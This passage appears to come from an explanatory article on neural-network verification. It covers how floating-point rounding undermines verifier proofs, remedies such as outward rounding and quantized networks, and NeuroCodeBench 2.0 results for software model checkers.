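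Even a correct certificate normally applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Checking one would have exposed the average-pooling bug, provided the checker read the network correctly, but it would not have ruled out the counterexamples that Jia and Rinard found, because those exist only in the programs that run the network.

### Taking rounding into account

A verifier can allow for rounding by making its bounds slightly wider. It rounds down each time it calculates a lower bound and up each time it calculates an upper bound. It also has to add the largest error that the network's own program could make. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They don't say this about GPUs, which PyRAT used in the 2026 competition.

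Jia and Rinard point out that such a proof depends on how the network is implemented. If an engineer switches to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower-precision arithmetic, the proof may no longer apply. They recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover. Exact solvers exist, but they would probably be slow, and their proofs would apply only to an exact implementation of the network, which common software does not provide.

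Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors disappear. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.001. Rounding each result to the nearest 0.01 then gives the exact value. More generally, if all values are multiples of s₀, all weights are multiples of s₁ and the error is at most E, it is enough that

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E$$

Binarized networks avoid most of the rounding problem, but they can be difficult to verify for other reasons, as with the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition.

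### Verifying the program itself

The most direct remedy is to check the code that runs the network, using the bounded model checkers and related tools that engineers use on ordinary software. These tools can model 32-bit arithmetic exactly, so given the code for SoftSign, such a tool could in principle find the two inputs near 15 that break the rule.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict for each program is known in advance, either because the researchers built the program around a known answer or because they tried every possible input. Trying every input is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

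On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the remaining 86%. About one in five of their verdicts was therefore wrong, which is far too many for tools meant to catch other tools' mistakes. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

Part of the difficulty is that C programs call outside code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, and that code behaves differently on different systems. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Scale is a more basic obstacle. In an earlier study, software verifiers could not prove that two methods of matrix multiplication give the same result once the inputs were larger than 10 by 10 by 10.

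Most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the first version of the collection of network code came out. The second version is now part of the yearly competition for software verifiers, but its effect on the tools' performance has been more moderate so far.
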